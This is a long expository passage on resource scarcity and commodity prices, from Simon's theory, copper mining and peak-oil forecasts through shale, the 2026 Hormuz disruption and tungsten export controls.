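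Forecasters who fitted Hubbert's curve to output made a similar mistake. On the logistic curve, yearly output divided by all output so far (P/Q) falls in a straight line as Q grows, and reaches zero when Q equals the total recoverable amount. A forecaster can therefore estimate the total by extending a line through past data. Rustad (2011), in *Peak Nothing*, did this for 17 raw materials. World oil data from 1970 to the early 1980s pointed to a total of 700 to 900 billion barrels, and later data to about 2,000 billion. The world has already produced about twice the first estimate. Plots made in 1995 would have suggested that platinum and cobalt were almost exhausted, but output of both metals then grew faster. Rustad cautions that this growth does not make any resource inexhaustible.

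Adelman looked for signs of scarcity in the price of oil still underground. Under Hotelling's rule, its value should rise at the rate of interest. He and Campbell Watkins collected the prices at which American companies sold reserves to each other between 1982 and 2002, and found that anyone who borrowed to buy and hold reserves would have lost money. But 1982 came just after the price peak of 1981, which made holding oil look worse than it would have from most other starting dates.

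### Making poorer ore pay

Copper miners moved from richer to poorer ore, as the theory of depletion assumes. American copper ore averaged about 2% copper around 1910, 0.9% in 1950, 0.6% in 1970 and less than 0.5% by 2000. Poorer ore means a mine has to move and treat more rock for each tonne of metal, which should have made copper more expensive. Yet the American price fell by about two thirds in real terms between 1970 and 2000, when it was 88 cents a pound.

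A tonne of ore is worth mining if its copper sells for more than it costs to dig and treat the ore. The lowest grade that pays is

g = c / (p · R)

where c is the cost of digging and treating a tonne of ore, p is the price of a tonne of copper, and R is the share of the copper that the mine recovers. Suppose that copper sells for $9,000 a tonne. An underground mine that spends $80 on each tonne of ore and recovers 90% of the copper needs a grade of 80/(9,000 × 0.9), or about 1%. An open pit that spends $20 a tonne can work ore of 0.25%.

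Open pits are cheap because miners remove the surface rock and dig from above, with machines far too big for a tunnel. They suit porphyry deposits, where a little copper is spread through a huge body of rock. Massive sulphide deposits are much richer, commonly 1 to 5% copper, but typically small, according to 911Metallurgist's *Copper Resources and Technology* (2016). Daniel Jackling started the first great copper pit in 1906 at Bingham Canyon in Utah, on ore of about 2% copper that many engineers thought too poor to mine. Pit trucks carried about 30 tonnes in the 1950s, and the largest now carry more than 350.

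Solvent extraction avoids grinding and smelting, two of the most expensive steps. It works like this:

1. Workers pile up broken ore on a waterproof pad and sprinkle it with weak sulphuric acid, which dissolves the copper over weeks or months.
2. They mix the liquid that drains out with an oily solvent containing a chemical that binds copper and little else.
3. The solvent floats to the top, and a stronger acid strips the copper from it into a small volume of clean solution.
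4. An electric current deposits the copper as sheets of nearly pure metal.

If leaching costs $8 per tonne of ore and recovers 60% of the copper, the lowest grade that pays is about 0.15%. Companies can then process rock they once dumped as waste. In 2005 leached copper made up 49% of American mine output, according to USGS's *Copper* (2007).

Simon's chain does not explain very well why the method spread. The copper price was low in the 1980s, and American companies adopted solvent extraction to survive against cheaper foreign mines. Clean-air rules also helped by forcing smelters to capture sulphur dioxide, which they turned into sulphuric acid that could be used for leaching. So low prices and regulation can also lead to invention.

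Weak acid works poorly on chalcopyrite, the mineral that holds most of the copper still in the ground. *Recent developments in primary copper supply in the United States* finds that only 21% of new American production comes from leaching that bypasses smelters. In 2025, copper sold for about $4.40 a pound in London, more than two and a half times its real price in 2000 and slightly below its real price in 1970. Chinese demand accounts for much of the rise since 2000. Better methods easily outweighed falling ore grades between 1970 and 2000, but they have done little more than offset them over the whole 55 years.

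### Substitutes, scrap and thrift

Simon argued that people want the services a material provides, such as copper's ability to carry electricity, rather than the material itself. Telephone cables show how another material can replace copper in carrying calls. The last copper telephone cable across the Atlantic opened in 1983 and could carry about 4,000 calls at once. The first optical fibre cable opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000. But telephone companies switched to get more capacity, at a time when copper was becoming cheaper in real terms.

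Price matters more in the choice of metal for power lines. Aluminium conducts about 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section. It weighs only half as much, however, because aluminium is less dense. One tonne of aluminium therefore replaces two tonnes of copper, and aluminium is cheaper to use when its price per tonne is less than twice copper's. In 2025 its price was about a quarter of copper's. Copper is still used in motors and other places where a thicker wire doesn't fit. Flanagan also lists plastic as a substitute for copper in water pipes and drains. Despite these substitutions, mines now produce more than three times as much copper as in 1970.

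Recycling worn-out products supplies less copper than the total for scrap suggests. Flanagan puts scrap at about 30% of American copper supply in 2025, but 760,000 of the 920,000 tonnes were factory offcuts. Only 160,000 tonnes came from worn-out products, about 7% of the copper that Americans used.

Even perfect recycling could not replace mining while use is growing. Suppose that copper products last L years and that use grows at a rate r. The copper that comes back this year is what people bought L years ago, which is a share of this year's use equal to

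share = e^(−rL)

If use of a metal grows 2.5% a year and the products containing it last 30 years, the metal in products reaching the end of their life each year equals about 47% of that year's use. *The Long-Term Availability of Copper* (International Copper Association, 2018) estimates that two-thirds of the copper produced since 1900 is still in use, so it is not yet available as scrap.

Nobody can recycle oil after burning it, so using less of it is more important. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that world oil use grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year between then and 1979. Use fell after the second price shock and took ten years to return to its 1979 level. At the pre-1973 growth rate, it would have reached its 2025 level of 103 million barrels a day by the mid-1980s.

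The American economy nearly quadrupled between 1973 and 2025, while its oil use rose by about a fifth, so each unit of output now takes about 70% less oil. Part of that decline occurred because factories that burned oil moved abroad. The figure for the whole world, which includes those factories wherever they are, fell by about 60%. High prices caused much of the decline. Oil-fired power stations generated about a quarter of the world's electricity in 1973 and generate less than 3% now. But a 1975 American law also required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars within ten years.

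Thrift and substitution slowed the growth of resource use but did not stop it. World energy use has increased sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute, while the world economy has grown fourteenfold. Energy use per unit of output therefore fell by 57%, or about 1.1% a year.

### Grain yields and birth rates

The famine forecasters of 1967 and 1968 underestimated new wheat and rice varieties that already existed. Traditional varieties put much of the extra growth from nitrogen fertiliser into tall stalks, so heavily fertilised plants would topple over before the harvest. Borlaug, working in Mexico, crossed local wheat with varieties descended from a short-stemmed Japanese one, and the first of the new wheats came out in 1962. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short-stemmed rice.

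The new short plants stayed upright under heavy doses of fertiliser. They put about half of their above-ground weight into grain, compared with about a third in tall varieties. Many also ripened sooner and did not depend on day length, so a farmer with irrigation could grow two crops a year. The seeds, fertiliser and water raised yields far more together than separately.

India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and reached about 117 million in 2025. The area under wheat more than doubled, and each hectare yielded about four times as much. These are FAO's approximate figures for all cereals in the world:

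| | 1961 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest (million tonnes) | 880 | 3,100 |
| Harvested area (million hectares) | 650 | 735 |
| Yield (tonnes per hectare) | 1.35 | 4.2 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser, all crops (million tonnes) | 12 | 110 |
| World population (billions) | 3.1 | 8.1 |

The harvest per person rose by about a third, almost entirely because of higher yields.

The Rockefeller Foundation began the Mexican programme in 1943 and joined the Ford Foundation in founding the rice institute in 1960. The foundations funded this research out of fear of famine rather than in response to prices, and real grain prices fell for much of the time that the breeders were at work. Governments then subsidised fertiliser and promised farmers a minimum price. Fear of famine may therefore have helped to prevent it, though most of the breeding came before the famous books that predicted famine.

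Malthus was roughly right that food increases in an arithmetical ratio. Since 1961 the average cereal yield has risen by about 46 kilograms per hectare every year, so its percentage growth has slowed from more than 3% a year to about 1.1%. A population that kept growing by 2.1% a year, as the world's did in the late 1960s, would have outgrown cereal yields by now.

Population growth has slowed from 2.1% a year in 1968 to less than 1%, because women now have about 2.2 children on average, compared with about five in the mid-1960s. If it had stayed at 2.1%, there would have been about 11 billion people by 2023, and that year's harvest would have provided about 280 kilograms of cereals per person, 15% less than in 1968. It actually provided about 380 kilograms, 17% more. This comparison overstates the shortfall, since farmers would have grown more for 11 billion people, but the increase in cereals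 per person was not due to higher yields alone.

Simon's theory does not explain why slower population growth made it easier to feed everyone, because he regarded population growth as a benefit in the long run. Births fell in Brazil, Thailand and Bangladesh without the compulsion that Ehrlich had been ready to use.

### Will there always be another substitute?

Success with copper or wheat doesn't guarantee that people will find the next substitute in time. Simon replied in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity* that a gambler judges a racehorse by its past races rather than by having a vet examine its bones. He accepted that the past is a good guide only while conditions stay the same. For minerals, he thought the relevant conditions were how fast miners move to poorer ore and how fast methods improve, and he saw no sign that improvement was slowing.

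The argument is reasonable for metals, which have two centuries of records. Aluminium smelters dissolve their raw material in molten cryolite. The only large natural source of cryolite, a mine in Greenland, ran out and closed in 1987, but by then smelters were using a synthetic version. Crops need phosphorus, and no other element can replace it. But known reserves of phosphate rock would last about 300 years at present use, and farmers waste much of the phosphorus they spread.

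When a deposit runs out, it hurts the people who live beside it more than the rest of the world. The Pacific island of Nauru had one of the world's highest average incomes in the 1970s, when it exported phosphate. By the early 2000s the best phosphate was gone, the government had wasted most of the savings, and the country was nearly bankrupt.

Simon also made the larger claim, quoted by Pooley and Tupy (2018) from the 1981 edition, that human resourcefulness can respond to shortages forever. Two centuries of data cannot establish that. Simon wrote that no scientific test could settle whether to treat the world's resources as an open or a closed system.

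The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued in *The Ingenuity Gap* that solving shortages takes new institutions as well as new machines, and that scarcity can set interest groups against each other and block reform. Simon agreed that institutions were decisive, pointing to North and South Korea, which started with the same culture and similar birth rates and ended up with very different living standards. But he treated institutions as a cause of scarcity or plenty, while Homer-Dixon thought scarcity could also damage them. Food supply per person has risen in most poor countries since the 1960s, so the gap Homer-Dixon feared has not been the general rule, though the history of groundwater in India fits his argument.

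### Energy and waste

A mine needs 1/(g · R) tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, where g is the ore grade and R is the share of the copper recovered. With 90% recovery, that is 56 tonnes at a grade of 2%, 222 tonnes at 0.5% and 444 tonnes at 0.25%. Each halving of the grade doubles the ore the mine must crush and the waste it must store.

The evidence supports the objection about waste more strongly than the one about energy. In a sample of large copper mines between 2003 and 2013, ore grades fell by about a quarter, which by itself would require a third more ore per tonne of copper. Energy use per tonne rose by only about 12%, because better equipment offset much of the effect of lower grades. Producing a tonne of copper takes roughly 50 gigajoules, so all the copper mined in 2025 took about 1.2 exajoules, or 0.2% of the world's energy supply. The world could meet even a large increase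 in that energy use.

Below a grade of about 0.1%, however, most copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate copper minerals, and freeing them would take many times more energy. The International Copper Association estimates that deposits hold 300 billion tonnes of copper in total, or over 10,000 years of output, but much of it lies too deep to reach with present methods. Ordinary crust contains only about 28 parts of copper per million, so a mine would have to process about 36,000 tonnes of rock to get one tonne of copper.

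### Damage that nobody pays for

The best-supported objection is that prices leave out pollution and climate damage. Energy use produced 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, up 1.1%, according to the Energy Institute. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne does $190 of damage, a figure the government has since stopped using. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes, so at that value it does about $80 of damage, more than the average price of crude in 2025. If the damage is even half that, oil is much too cheap, and the world has more of it than it can safely burn.

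Simon's chain cannot start without a price, because nobody earns money by avoiding damage that is free to cause. Simon himself required that people pay the full costs they impose on others, so this objection limits his theory more than it refutes it. The process seems to work when governments supply the missing price. A 1990 US law capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade permits to emit it. Those emissions have since fallen by more than 90%, at a much lower cost than the industry had predicted. Subsidies have had a similar effect on solar power, which grew by about 30% in 2025, although fossil fuels still provide 86% of the world's energy.

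Groundwater often has no price either. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab, who grow much of the wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, get free electricity for their pumps and take out about one and a half times as much water as rain puts back. The price of water does not rise as the water table falls, so farmers have little reason to save any. Their unions have resisted charges for electricity, which is the kind of obstacle Homer-Dixon described. The high yields of recent decades have therefore depended partly on water that the state will not have later.

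The evidence on soil is more mixed. Ploughed fields in many regions lose soil faster than it forms, and extra fertiliser can hide the loss for years. But a farmer who owns a field has a reason to look after it, and average yields are still rising.

In an open fishery, a higher price makes the stock shrink faster, because no one owns the fish until they are caught and the price attracts more boats. The share of the world's fish stocks that FAO classes as overfished has risen from about 10% in the mid-1970s to more than a third, and the wild catch at sea has hardly grown since the late 1980s. Fish farms have supplied nearly all the growth in the fish supply since then, so people have a substitute even where the wild stock has collapsed. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had fallen to about 1% of its earlier size, and reopened a small commercial fishery only in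 2024.

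## Chinese demand, peak oil, shale and new wars, 2000–2026

When Julian Simon died in February 1998, most commodities were cheap and still getting cheaper. By 2011 oil, copper and iron ore each cost at least three and a half times as much as in 2001, after inflation, and a new set of writers concluded that depletion had finally arrived. The table gives yearly average prices in 2025 dollars. Brent, a North Sea crude, is the benchmark for most oil carried by tanker.

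| | 2001 | 2011 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude (per barrel) | $44 | $159 | $59 | $69 |
| Copper (per tonne) | $2,900 | $12,600 | $6,500 | $9,900 |
| Iron ore (per tonne) | $55 | $240 | $78 | $98 |

### China's building boom

Between 2000 and 2011 China's urban population grew by about 230 million, and the new residents needed homes, railways and power lines. Chinese steel output rose from about 130 million tonnes a year to 700 million, an increase that made up more than four-fifths of world growth. China used about 12% of the world's refined copper in 2000 and 40% in 2011, while other countries' combined use fell. Its oil use doubled to almost 10 million barrels a day.

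Producers were badly prepared for the growth in demand. Real metal prices had mostly fallen since 1980, and mining companies had cut their exploration budgets from about $5.2 billion in 1997 to $1.9 billion in 2002. Oil companies had also cut back after crude fell to about $10 a barrel in the winter of 1998–99. By 2004 growing demand had taken up most of the spare OPEC capacity left over from the 1980s. Hamilton attributes the oil price spike of 2007–08 to strong demand and to world oil production that had hardly grown since 2005. Kilian, using a statistical model, likewise attributes most of the rise after 2003 to aggregate demand.

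A new copper mine can take more than ten years to develop, so prices stayed high until the mines that companies had planned during the boom opened. Exploration budgets passed $20 billion in 2012. Mine output rose from about 16 million tonnes of copper in 2011 to 20 million in 2016, by which time Chinese construction had slowed and the real price had halved. The rise in output while the price fell shows that a shortage of ore had not caused the high prices.

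The weak dollar exaggerated the boom. Between 2002 and 2008 the average price of copper rose 4.5-fold in dollars but only 2.9-fold in euros. Iron ore, which had almost no futures market for most of those years, rose in price as much as copper did. This is evidence against some politicians' claim that investors in commodity futures were to blame for the boom.

The price of oil also fell too fast in 2008 to have been set by depletion. Brent reached its highest price ever, $146.08, on 3 July 2008, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). It was below $40 by Christmas because the financial crisis had cut demand. It passed $100 again early in 2011, after China spent heavily to revive its economy.

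### Forecasts of a world peak in oil output

The best-known forecast of these years came out in March 1998, when oil was cheap and Brent was at about $13 a barrel. Campbell and Laherrère (1998), in *The End of Cheap Oil*, predicted that world output of conventional oil would begin to decline "probably within 10 years". Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère had spent their careers in oil companies. They thought the date when output began to fall mattered much more than the date when oil ran out, because prices would rise once output was falling, unless demand fell too. Industry reports at the time promised another fifty years of cheap oil, according to a summary that Laherrère reprints in *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"*.

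They calculated that the world had produced about 800 billion barrels and could recover about 1,000 billion more. They did not trust official reserve figures, because six OPEC countries had raised theirs by between 42% and 197% in the late 1980s, when larger reserves could bring larger quotas. When a company raised its estimate for an old field, they counted the extra oil in the year the field was discovered. Counted this way, discoveries had peaked in the 1960s. They then applied Hubbert's method to the whole world, as *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018) recounts.

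Other forecasters had made similar calculations before them. This selection comes from a table published by the IAEE, the international association of energy economists:

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected peak | Total recoverable oil assumed (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Hubbert | 1995 | 2,000 |
| 1981 | World Bank | plateau around 2000 | 1,900 |
| 1995 | Petroconsultants | 2005 | 1,800 |
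| 1997 | Edwards | 2020 | 2,836 |
| 1998 | International Energy Agency | 2014 | 2,300 |
| 1999 | Campbell | around 2010 | 2,000 |
| 2000 | Bartlett | 2004 or 2019 | 2,000 or 3,000 |

Most of the estimates of total oil are similar, but the forecast peak dates get later. Hubbert made his forecast before the second oil shock, after which oil use fell for several years, so the same stock lasted longer. Bartlett's two dates are only fifteen years apart, although the later one assumes 50 percent more oil.

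Campbell and Laherrère's total of 1,800 billion barrels was too small. By Rystad's count, the world had produced 1,572 billion barrels by the end of 2024, roughly 50 billion of them from shale and oil sands, which Campbell and Laherrère had excluded. On a logistic curve with their total, conventional output should by then have fallen to about half its peak, but it has stayed within several percent of its highest level.

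They were partly right, though, because output of conventional crude stopped growing in about 2005, well within their ten years. Since then, nearly all the growth in supply has come from shale, oil sands and liquids extracted from natural gas, most of which cost more to produce than the oil of the 1990s. Even in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand more sharply than at any time since the Second World War, Brent averaged about $42 a barrel, twice its 1998 price in real terms. Depletion of the cheapest fields outside OPEC probably explains part of that difference. Another part is explained by OPEC and its allies, which were holding back millions of barrels a day.

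Forecasters who expected the low prices of the 1990s to last did no better. In March 1999 *The Economist* suggested that oil might be heading for $5 a barrel, but by the end of the year it cost about $25.

### Simmons's bet and Grantham's new paradigm

Matthew Simmons, the banker who lost the 2005 bet on $200 oil, made a more specific argument than Campbell and Laherrère. In *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) he used technical papers by Saudi oil engineers to argue that Saudi Arabia's giant fields were old and close to decline. That August, a cover story in *The New York Times Magazine* repeated his predictions of soaring prices. The story prompted the journalist John Tierney to call Simmons and propose the bet, Tierney recalls in a column reprinted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette as *Economic Optimism?* (2010).

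*The PR of PO* (2005), a post on Econbrowser, an economics blog started by Hamilton, dismissed the bet as publicity. It argued that if Simmons was sure of $200 oil, he could have bought contracts for delivery in 2010 at about a third of that price and made a fortune. It also argued that believers in peak oil needed to explain why plenty of traders were eager to take the other side.

In July 2008, when oil was above $140, Simmons still had a chance of winning his bet with Tierney. Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) points out that Tierney had not won easily. But the 2010 average of just under $80 was only about $71 in 2005 dollars, about a tenth above the 2005 price. Simmons died in August 2010, before the bet closed. He had expected Saudi Arabia's crude output to fall, but it averaged a record of about 10.5 million barrels a day in 2022.

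In April 2011 Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, wrote in *Time to Wake Up*, a letter to clients, that an index of 33 commodities had fallen by 70% in real terms over the century to 2002, or about 1.2% a year, and had then regained the whole loss in eight years. He concluded that the days of falling prices were "over forever", because resources were finite and demand from China and other poor countries was growing.

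To show that the boom was unusual, he measured how far each price stood from its old trend and calculated the odds of a gap that large arising by chance. They were 1 in 2.2 million for iron ore and 1 in 17,000 for copper. The calculation assumes that prices are scattered around their trend in a bell curve, as people's heights are around the average. But a commodity price that is high this year will probably be high next year too, because new mines are slow to open, and during a boom it can move much further from its trend than a bell curve would predict. The odds were evidence that something unusual had happened to demand, which was already widely known, but not that it would last.

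Prices peaked in 2011, the year Grantham wrote. Iron ore, his most extreme case, was about 60% cheaper in real terms in 2025 than in 2011. He had warned clients that a slowdown in China might cause a sharp fall, which he expected to be temporary. Copper supports him better, since its real price in 2025 was still more than three times that of 2001. But copper was close to its lowest price of the century in 2001, and Grantham's trend line ended near that low.

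### How shale oil became profitable

Campbell and Laherrère knew that shale contained oil, but they did not expect it to matter soon. Shale is the rock in which most oil forms. Its pores are so small and so poorly connected that the oil hardly moves, and a vertical well drains only the little that lies beside it. Two techniques changed that in combination:

1. A crew drills down two or three kilometres, then turns the drill until it runs sideways through the oil-bearing layer for another two or three kilometres. A layer thirty metres thick then touches the well along its whole horizontal length.
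2. The crew seals off a short stretch of the pipe, blasts holes in it and pumps in water, sand and a few chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock.
3. When the pressure drops, the sand stays in the cracks and holds them open, so that oil can flow to the well.
4. The crew repeats the process for the next stretch, often several dozen times in one well.

A simple formula shows why this came to pay. The price at which a well breaks even is

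p = (D/N + o) / (1 − s)

where D is the cost of drilling and fracturing it, N is the number of barrels it will ever produce, o is the running cost per barrel, and s is the share of the revenue that goes to the landowner and the state. Suppose that a well costs $8 million and yields 200,000 barrels, that running costs are $12 a barrel and that the landowner and the state take a quarter. It breaks even at (40 + 12)/0.75, or $69 a barrel. With a longer horizontal section and more sand, a well that costs $9 million might yield 450,000 barrels and break even at $43. These are round figures without interest, but companies made gains of about this size during the 2010s.

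Mitchell Energy, a Texas company looking for gas, learned to fracture shale cheaply in the late 1990s, while gas prices were low. It had help from a 1980 federal tax credit for gas from difficult rocks and from government research begun after the first oil shock. The fear of shortage in the 1970s therefore contributed to the surplus forty years later. High prices after 2003 then paid for thousands of wells and led companies to use the method for oil, first in North Dakota and later in Texas. Low interest rates also helped, because shale companies relied on investors, who for most of the 2010s put in more cash than they got back.

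American crude output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 9 million in 2015. A typical shale well loses about two-thirds of its flow within a year, so companies must keep drilling to maintain output. This rapid decline also helps shale output respond quickly to prices. A shale company can add or drop wells within months of a price change, while an offshore field takes many years to develop.

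### The price falls of 2014–2016 and 2020

Brent crude fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to $28 in January 2016. American oil output grew by more than a million barrels a day in 2014, while growth in Chinese demand slowed and the dollar rose. On 27 November 2014 OPEC's ministers decided not to cut production. Saudi Arabia did not want to lose customers, as it had in the early 1980s, and it hoped cheap oil would drive the shale companies out of business.

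Many shale producers went bankrupt, and American output fell by about a million barrels a day. But the survivors cut their costs, and output was growing again soon after OPEC, Russia and several other producers agreed at the end of 2016 to limit supply. The World Bank's *Inflationary Pressures Ease, But Geopolitical Tensions Cloud Outlook* (2025) reviews commodity agreements and concludes that OPEC struggles to keep its market power when prices are high, because high prices attract new competitors.

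On 20 April 2020 a shortage of storage tanks pushed the main American oil price below zero, and it closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. Lockdowns against Covid-19 had cut world oil use by about a fifth, just after Saudi Arabia and Russia had raised their output in a dispute. The contract for May delivery was due to expire the next day, and anyone still holding it would have to collect 1,000 barrels per contract at Cushing, Oklahoma, where other companies had already filled or rented the tanks. Traders with nowhere to store the oil paid others to take it. Brent, which buyers can load onto ships, closed above $25 that day, and the American price was positive again a day later.

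The collapse also makes 2020 a misleading starting point for measuring later price rises. Vorisek, Agnolucci and colleagues (2025), in *Commodity Markets Outlook*, report that the World Bank's commodity index rose by about 125% between 2020 and 2022, and that most of the rise was a recovery from the pandemic and the rest was largely due to the war in Ukraine.

### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Russia was the world's second-largest exporter of crude oil when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Brent rose from about $97 the day before to $128 on 8 March. Wheat passed $12 a bushel in Chicago because the two countries supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports and the war had closed Ukraine's ports.

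Oil supply fell much less than buyers had feared. Russian output dropped by about a million barrels a day in April and recovered most of that within months, because India and China bought at a discount the oil that Europe refused. Brent ended the year at about $86, below its price before the invasion. Wheat returned to its pre-war price by late summer, before most of Ukraine's exports had resumed. According to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025), Brent averaged $82.60 in 2023 and $80.70 in 2024.

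### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The world had too much oil early in 2026. In late February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and attacks on ships almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. About 35% of the crude oil shipped by sea normally passes through it, according to the World Bank's *Commodity prices forecast to rise by 16% this year* (2026). Pipelines can carry only part of that, so Gulf producers filled their storage tanks and then had to shut wells. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* (2026) puts the fall in world supply in March at 10.1 million barrels a day, the largest disruption on record.

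Brent's closing price has swung widely since:

| Date in 2026 | Brent, per barrel | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | $59.96 | Surplus of oil |
| 31 March | $118.35 | Strait almost closed |
| End of June | about $73 | After a ceasefire in April |
| 30 October | $117.64 | New fighting in the Gulf and the Red Sea |
| 4 December | $91.63 | Gulf exports above 80% of their pre-war level in November |

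Morningstar gives the prices for January and March. Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026) gives the October price and the gain since June, from which the June price is calculated. The price rose by $46 in March, the largest monthly rise on record. World Bank economists find that when war or politics cuts oil output by 1%, the price rises by 11.5% on average. At that rate, the loss of nearly a tenth of world supply should have more than doubled the price, but it rose by about 65%. The surplus at the start of the year probably limited the rise, governments released emergency stocks, and many traders expected the strait to reopen.

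Besides the fighting at sea, the World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026) lists an attack on the pipeline that carries Saudi oil to the Red Sea and a series of attacks on Russian oil facilities as causes of the second peak. Brent then fell by almost 19% in November, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026), as Gulf producers kept exporting despite the attacks. American output had reached almost 14 million barrels a day in September. A weak American jobs report pushed the price down further on 4 December (AsiaOne, *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build*, 2026).

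As in the 1970s, the lost output stayed in the ground, but the war used up stored oil. The American strategic reserve had fallen to 270.5 million barrels by late November, its lowest level since August 1982. Governments will want to refill their reserves, which will add to demand for some time after the fighting ends. In real terms, the price peak of March 2026 was little more than half that of 2008, when oil reached $146, or about $220 in 2026 money.

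### A test of forecasting

The World Bank publishes price forecasts every April and October. The table compares three forecasts for 2026, the last made when most of the year was over. Percentages are changes from the 2025 average.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent, per barrel | $60 | $86 | $91 |
| All commodities | −7% | +16% | +23% |
| Energy | −10% | +24% | +32% |
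| Metals and minerals | 0% | +17% | +25% |
| Precious metals | +5% | +42% | +40% |
| Fertilisers | −5% | +31% | +14% |

The October 2026 figures come from the World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026). A year earlier the Bank had expected commodity prices to fall to their lowest level in six years.

Energy accounts for about 26 of the 30 percentage points by which the forecast for all commodities missed, because it makes up about 61% of the overall index at 2025 prices and the forecast for it was wrong by 42 points.

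The Bank's economists had expected a growing oil surplus to push Brent down to $60, and it closed at $59.96 on 7 January, before the war. They had judged supply and demand well, and the war caused almost all of the forecast's later error.

The Bank's forecasters listed geopolitical conflict among the risks that could raise prices. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, and Brent had briefly approached $80. But nobody could have known the date of a larger war, and an unlikely event has little effect on a forecast of the average price. If the Bank had seen a one in ten chance of a closure that would add $31 to the year's average, allowing for it would have raised the forecast by only $3, to $63. The forecasters could reasonably have published a much wider range around $60, extending further above it than below.

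They did so in April 2026, with a central forecast of $86 and a range of $95 to $115 if the disruption lasted longer. The central forecast assumed that the worst would pass in May and that exports would be back to about their pre-war level by the last quarter. That was optimistic, because the ceasefire was only temporary and Iran's ports were still under naval blockade, and it proved wrong when fighting resumed in the summer. The April forecast for fertilisers was too high, because the price of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser made from natural gas, fell back in the third quarter.

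The error on metals was easier to avoid. The Bank's 2025 table put copper at $9,800 a tonne in 2026, although copper was already selling for more than $10,500 when its economists closed their data in mid-October. A mudslide had shut most of the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, one of the world's largest, in September, and China had capped its aluminium output years earlier. The same October outlook mentioned that data centres could push up copper and aluminium prices. A follow-up, the World Bank's *Metal prices poised to strengthen further*, reported that the Bank's metals index had jumped by 6% in October. The economists had most of the evidence for higher prices but forecast an average close to that of 2025.

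### Record prices for copper, aluminium and tin

All three metals reached record nominal prices in 2026. Copper hit $14,779 a tonne on 8 September, according to Mining Weekly's *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). By 24 November it had fallen by a fifth, to $11,826 at the close.

Tariffs explain much of this movement. The American government had been considering a tariff on imports of refined copper, and its Commerce Department was due to give its advice by the end of June. A 15% tariff would make a tonne already inside the United States worth up to 15% more than a tonne outside. Traders shipped copper there in anticipation, and buyers elsewhere had to pay more for what was left. Smith (2026), in *US tariff threat upends copper surplus as prices test all-time peak*, cites analysts who saw no global shortage in August, even though copper was close to its record price.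 World stocks were fairly high, but most of them were in American warehouses.

In November the movement reversed. Traders began to ask about shipping some of the American stock abroad again, according to MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026), and investors doubted that spending on artificial intelligence would raise copper demand as much as they had hoped. Tin fell 7.3% on 24 November alone.

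Supply was tight as well. Copper mines produced nearly 1% less in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Prokerala's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026) attributes the longer rise in price to ageing mines that cannot keep up with demand from power grids and data centres. Of the three metals, copper offers the best case for depletion, because ore grades fall as mines age. But much of the recent shortfall came from accidents, the largest at Grasberg, whose owners expect to restore output by late 2027. Depletion also works too slowly to explain a fall of a fifth in eleven weeks. The September price was not a record in real terms either, since copper's peak of about $10,190 in February 2011 is worth around $15,000 in 2026 money.

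Aluminium ore is plentiful, and the metal's price depends mainly on smelters and electricity. The World Bank's *Metal prices surge as supply pressures intensify* (2026) attributes the price rise to the war, because the Middle East supplies about 7% of seaborne aluminium, and to China's limit of 45 million tonnes a year on its own output, set to curb emissions. China smelts about 60% of the world's aluminium and has almost reached the limit. The paper attributes tin's rise to regulatory and operating problems in the main producing countries and a lack of new mines. Even at its record nominal price, tin was far cheaper in real terms than in 1980, when Simon and Ehrlich made their bet and tin cost about $75,000 a tonne in today's money.

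Demand for iron ore also depends on China, and Grantham had thought iron ore the commodity least likely to return to its old price trend. In 2026 its price was falling because Chinese builders were using less steel and the huge Simandou mine in Guinea had begun to ship ore.

### Export controls on tungsten

Tungsten, which earned Simon part of his winnings in 1990, later became scarce because of government restrictions. China mines 79% of the world's tungsten and does 86% of the industrial processing, according to China Money Network's *China's Tungsten Export Restrictions Impact Global Industry* (2026). In February 2025 China began requiring export licences, and it also lowered its mining quotas. The price rose from under $500 to more than $3,000 per metric ton unit, which contains 10 kilograms of tungsten oxide.

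Cao and Patel-Campbell (2026), in *Tungsten markets fragmenting as domestic Chinese APT market diverges from exports*, found that by June 2026 Chinese domestic prices and export prices for the main traded tungsten compound had moved apart. If the ore had been running out, buyers in China and abroad would have faced much the same increase. Depletion may still have played a small part, because China has mined its best deposits for a century and sets its quotas partly to conserve what is left. But China holds 53% of known reserves, and the countries that hold the rest mine only a fifth of the world's output.

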